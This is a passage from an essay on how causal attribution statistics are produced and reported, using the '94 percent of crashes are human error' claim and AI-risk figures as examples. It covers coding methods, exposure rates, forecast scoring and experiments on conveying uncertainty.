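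Filming drivers is also expensive. Virginia Tech received more than $50 million for the project, which yielded 905 usable crashes. The cameras recorded no sound, so coders could not reliably tell whether a driver was singing or on a hands-free call.

Companies that run AI agents can collect control periods much more easily, because their computers already log the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose an agent deletes something important in 40 of a million runs, and in 30 of those 40 it had an administrator's permissions. If it has those permissions in 20 percent of all runs, deletions are 12 times as likely in those runs, and removing the permissions might prevent 69 percent of the incidents. If it has them in 75 percent of all runs, the data show no link between permissions and deletions. The figure "75 percent of incidents involved excessive permissions" would be the same in both cases.

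Incident rates also depend on the unit of exposure. If an older agent causes one incident per 1,000 one-hour tasks and its successor causes two per 1,000 eight-hour tasks, the successor causes twice as many incidents per task but a quarter as many per hour. A company should publish both rates, since it could otherwise pick the more flattering one. Outsiders can't calculate either rate unless the company discloses how much its agents work, and few companies would want to do that before their competitors.

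### Better coding

The easiest way to improve a coding form is to let it record more than one cause. Publishers can then report both the share of events in which a factor was present and the share in which it was the only factor. For human factors in the Indiana study, those shares are 93 and 57 percent. Readers who see both figures are unlikely to conclude that roads and cars account for only the remaining 7 percent.

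Recording only one code per event can also make a danger look small. Motor Authority's *NHTSA report reveals excessive speed responsible for only 5% of crashes* uses the same national survey as the 94 percent figure. Its 5 percent is the share of crashes in which going too fast for conditions was the single "critical pre-crash event". When the insurance institute's researchers counted all the driver factors in those files, they found speeding in at least 23 percent of crashes. People who like driving fast and people who sell self-driving cars could both cite a convenient figure from the same survey.

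Adding more cause categories to a crash form doesn't help if nobody could have seen the cause. Owens, Dingus and colleagues (2018) note in *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* that US government statistics attribute only 1 to 2 percent of crashes to drowsy driving. Dingus used cameras to measure how long drivers' eyes were closed, and found signs of drowsiness in about 10 percent of crashes and 6 percent of ordinary driving. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* lists a phone in use in 404 of 36,297 fatal crashes, or about 1 percent. That figure is probably too low, because distraction often leaves no trace and drivers are reluctant to admit to it. A published percentage should therefore come with a list of what the coders examined.

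Two people should code each event without seeing each other's answers, and the publisher should report how often they agreed before discussing their differences. Even good studies omit this figure. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) had two researchers code thousands of news stories without knowing which experimental group each story belonged to, which is good practice. But they report a "final concordance" of 100 percent, reached after resolving every disagreement, which doesn't show how often the two initially disagreed. Publishers should also report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

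Coders can be blind to the outcome as well. If they watched footage that stopped just before a possible crash, mixed with clips of ordinary driving, they could not call a speed excessive merely because the car had crashed. The same method would work for logs of AI agents if they were cut off before showing whether the task succeeded. It can't be used when investigators first learn of a crash from the wreckage.

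The choice of standard also affects the result, so coders could apply two, such as what was normal for a car in 2010 and what is normal now. If a share changes greatly between the two, it depends more on expectations than on crashes.

All this takes labor. The three experts who looked for decisive errors in the logs of AI agents needed about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, having two people code the 1,642 runs in the largest study of why teams of agents fail would take about 1,500 hours. A compromise is to have two people code a random sample. But two coders trained on the same manual can make the same mistakes, so high agreement between them doesn't guarantee that their coding is correct.

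### Forecasts that can be wrong

A survey of opinions about AI catastrophe can't use control periods, but it can include its exact questions, with the definition of the disaster, the deadline and any conditions, and the full distribution of answers. "A quarter said zero, half said 5 percent or less, and the average was 14 percent" still fits in one sentence, and unlike "researchers say 5 percent", it doesn't suggest that researchers agree.

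Because the wording of a question affects the answers, surveys should give different versions to randomly chosen groups and report every result. Splitting a survey four ways doubles the margin of error for each version, and nobody can say which wording is correct, but the spread between versions at least shows how firm the opinions are.

Surveys could also ask experts for the probability of a disaster with and without a particular policy. An expert who says 10 percent without a licensing law and 6 percent with it is estimating that the law would remove 40 percent of the risk. That estimate is still an opinion, but it is about the decision a government faces, which is whether to pass the law.

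For questions that get an answer, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved that result, so the superforecasters' score was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Anyone who had said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so forecasters average the score over many questions. They can't improve their expected score by stating a number they don't believe.

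The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of unrelated events a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.1 percent chance, and the first is right. It would take about 2,000 such events to tell reliably from their scores that the first forecaster was better, and for human extinction there will never be one event to score.

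Instead of asking only about 2100, a survey can ask whether an AI agent will cause a power cut affecting a million people by the end of 2028. Someone must decide in advance what evidence will settle the question. "An agent had control of the affected equipment within the previous hour" is easier to check than "AI caused the power cut" because it doesn't require anyone to establish the cause. NHTSA's reporting rule for automated vehicles similarly works without a finding of fault. But the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that accuracy on near-term questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on distant ones.

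### Do caveats survive?

NHTSA printed a clear disclaimer with the 94 percent figure, but hardly anyone repeated it. Adams and colleagues tested whether such caveats have to get lost by randomly assigning 312 press releases about health research, from nine British press offices, to four groups. For the first group, they suggested rewording the headline and main claims to match the evidence, so that "wine increases cancer risk" became "wine may increase cancer risk" if the study had only observed drinkers. For the second, they suggested stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got an irrelevant word change. The press offices were free to refuse the changes.

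The researchers then examined 2,257 resulting news stories. The first column below compares the groups as randomly assigned, whatever the press offices did with the suggestions. The second compares releases by what they actually said when they went out:

| | Suggestion made / not made | Wording present / absent |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| News stories that said whether the study could show cause | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
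| Press releases that got any coverage, with or without a statement about cause | 53% / 56% | 66% / 52% |

Only the randomized comparison can show that the suggestions had an effect, and among these results it found a statistically significant difference only for headlines. The test was weak because many press offices had begun to write cautiously on their own and others rejected the suggestions. The second column shows much larger differences, but the offices that include caveats may differ in other ways, and their research may attract more careful reporters.

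Journalists almost never added a caveat that the press release lacked, so if the release leaves it out, readers almost certainly won't see it. Even when the release included the caveat, four out of five stories dropped it. Journalists seem to have kept wording in the headline more often than a separate warning like NHTSA's.

The trial found no sign that caution reduces coverage. The three-point difference between the randomized groups was small enough to be chance, and press releases that contained statements about cause got more coverage than those that didn't.

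A second worry is that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust the number or its publisher. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

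Over the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague warning. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" trusted it about as much as those who saw 3.9 percent alone. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with 10,519 people and figures about COVID-19 in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Publishers should therefore prefer a range to a vague warning. The word "estimated" did no harm, but readers hardly noticed it.

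Readers also didn't see the number as significantly more or less certain when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range. These experiments measured trust, not whether anyone understood the number or made a better decision because of it.

Adding only a range to the 94 percent figure would make it more misleading, because "94 percent, plus or minus 2.2 points" looks scientific but covers only sampling error. A sentence describing what the coders did would tell readers more, though these experiments didn't test one.

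### A short form, and two rewritten sentences

Anyone who publishes an attribution statistic should be able to fill in the eight entries in the form below. A blank entry is also useful information. The AI example is the share of risks that the AI Risk Repository attributes to AI systems.

| | "94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error" | "AI systems cause 42 percent of AI risks" |
|---|---|---|
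| Unit | A US crash in 2005–2007 that brought an ambulance and disabled a car; 5,471 crashes, weighted to represent the country | A category of risk named in one of 74 documents; 1,480 categories with enough detail to code |
| Coder | A researcher sent to the scene | The repository's researchers, without independent double coding of every risk |
| Rule for choosing a cause | The immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable, often the last failure | Who or what the document presents as causing the risk |
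| Codes allowed | Normally one: driver, vehicle or environment | One: human, AI or other |
| What was inspected | The scene, drivers, witnesses and mostly the outside of vehicles | The text of the documents, not any actual harm |
| Exposure | None | None |
| Range | 2.2 points either way for sampling, nothing for coding | 36 to 50 percent, depending on how the 245 uncoded risks would have been coded |
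| Inference not licensed | That nothing else caused the crashes, or that replacing drivers would prevent 94 percent of them | That AI systems cause 42 percent of harm, or that fixing them would prevent that share |

(The 36 and 50 percent come from assuming that none or all of the uncoded risks belong to AI systems.)

The 94 percent claim could be rewritten as: "In a survey of US crashes from 2005 to 2007, researchers normally recorded one immediate reason per crash, and they assigned that reason to the driver in about 93 percent of crashes. This does not show how many crashes better roads, better cars or automation would prevent." NHTSA's published totals give 93 percent, not 94.

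The AI sentence could read: "Of the risk categories that researchers could code in 74 documents about AI risk, 42 percent have an AI system rather than a person as the cause, a figure that reflects what authors write about, not how much harm AI does."

Both sentences are too long for a poster, whereas the original crash claim has ten words. A politician who says "ninety-four percent" will usually beat an opponent who explains what a critical reason is. Advocates who give up simple numbers while their opponents keep using them may lose the argument, and with it a policy that would have saved lives. The results on press releases and unemployment statistics don't answer this objection, because no trial has tested careful figures against simple ones in a public debate.

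A careful figure can be short. "Allowed one reason per crash, investigators picked the driver 93 percent of the time" takes fourteen words, and the condition comes first, where it is hard to cut. "Of the AI risks listed in 74 documents, 42 percent start with the AI" is about as short. Sometimes a different number is simpler and better. "Waymo's cars crash 68 percent less often per mile than human drivers in four cities" is as easy to remember as the 94 percent claim and much closer to what a city council needs to know.

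Simple figures can also be discredited. MIT Sloan's claim about AI and ransomware was highly quotable, but the school had to withdraw the paper within months of critics reading its sources. Criticism may even improve how causes are reported. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that press releases exaggerated causes less often after a study of such exaggeration was published, although other changes over the same period could explain the drop.

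Campaigners have little reason to fill in the form, but agencies, journals and university press offices, where most of these numbers start, can require their own staff to do it. NHTSA's statisticians had already written nearly everything in the left-hand column by 2015. If the agency had required its speeches and web pages to include the entry on codes allowed, the 94 percent sentence would have been perhaps six words longer. Anyone quoting the agency would then have had to keep those words or deliberately cut them.
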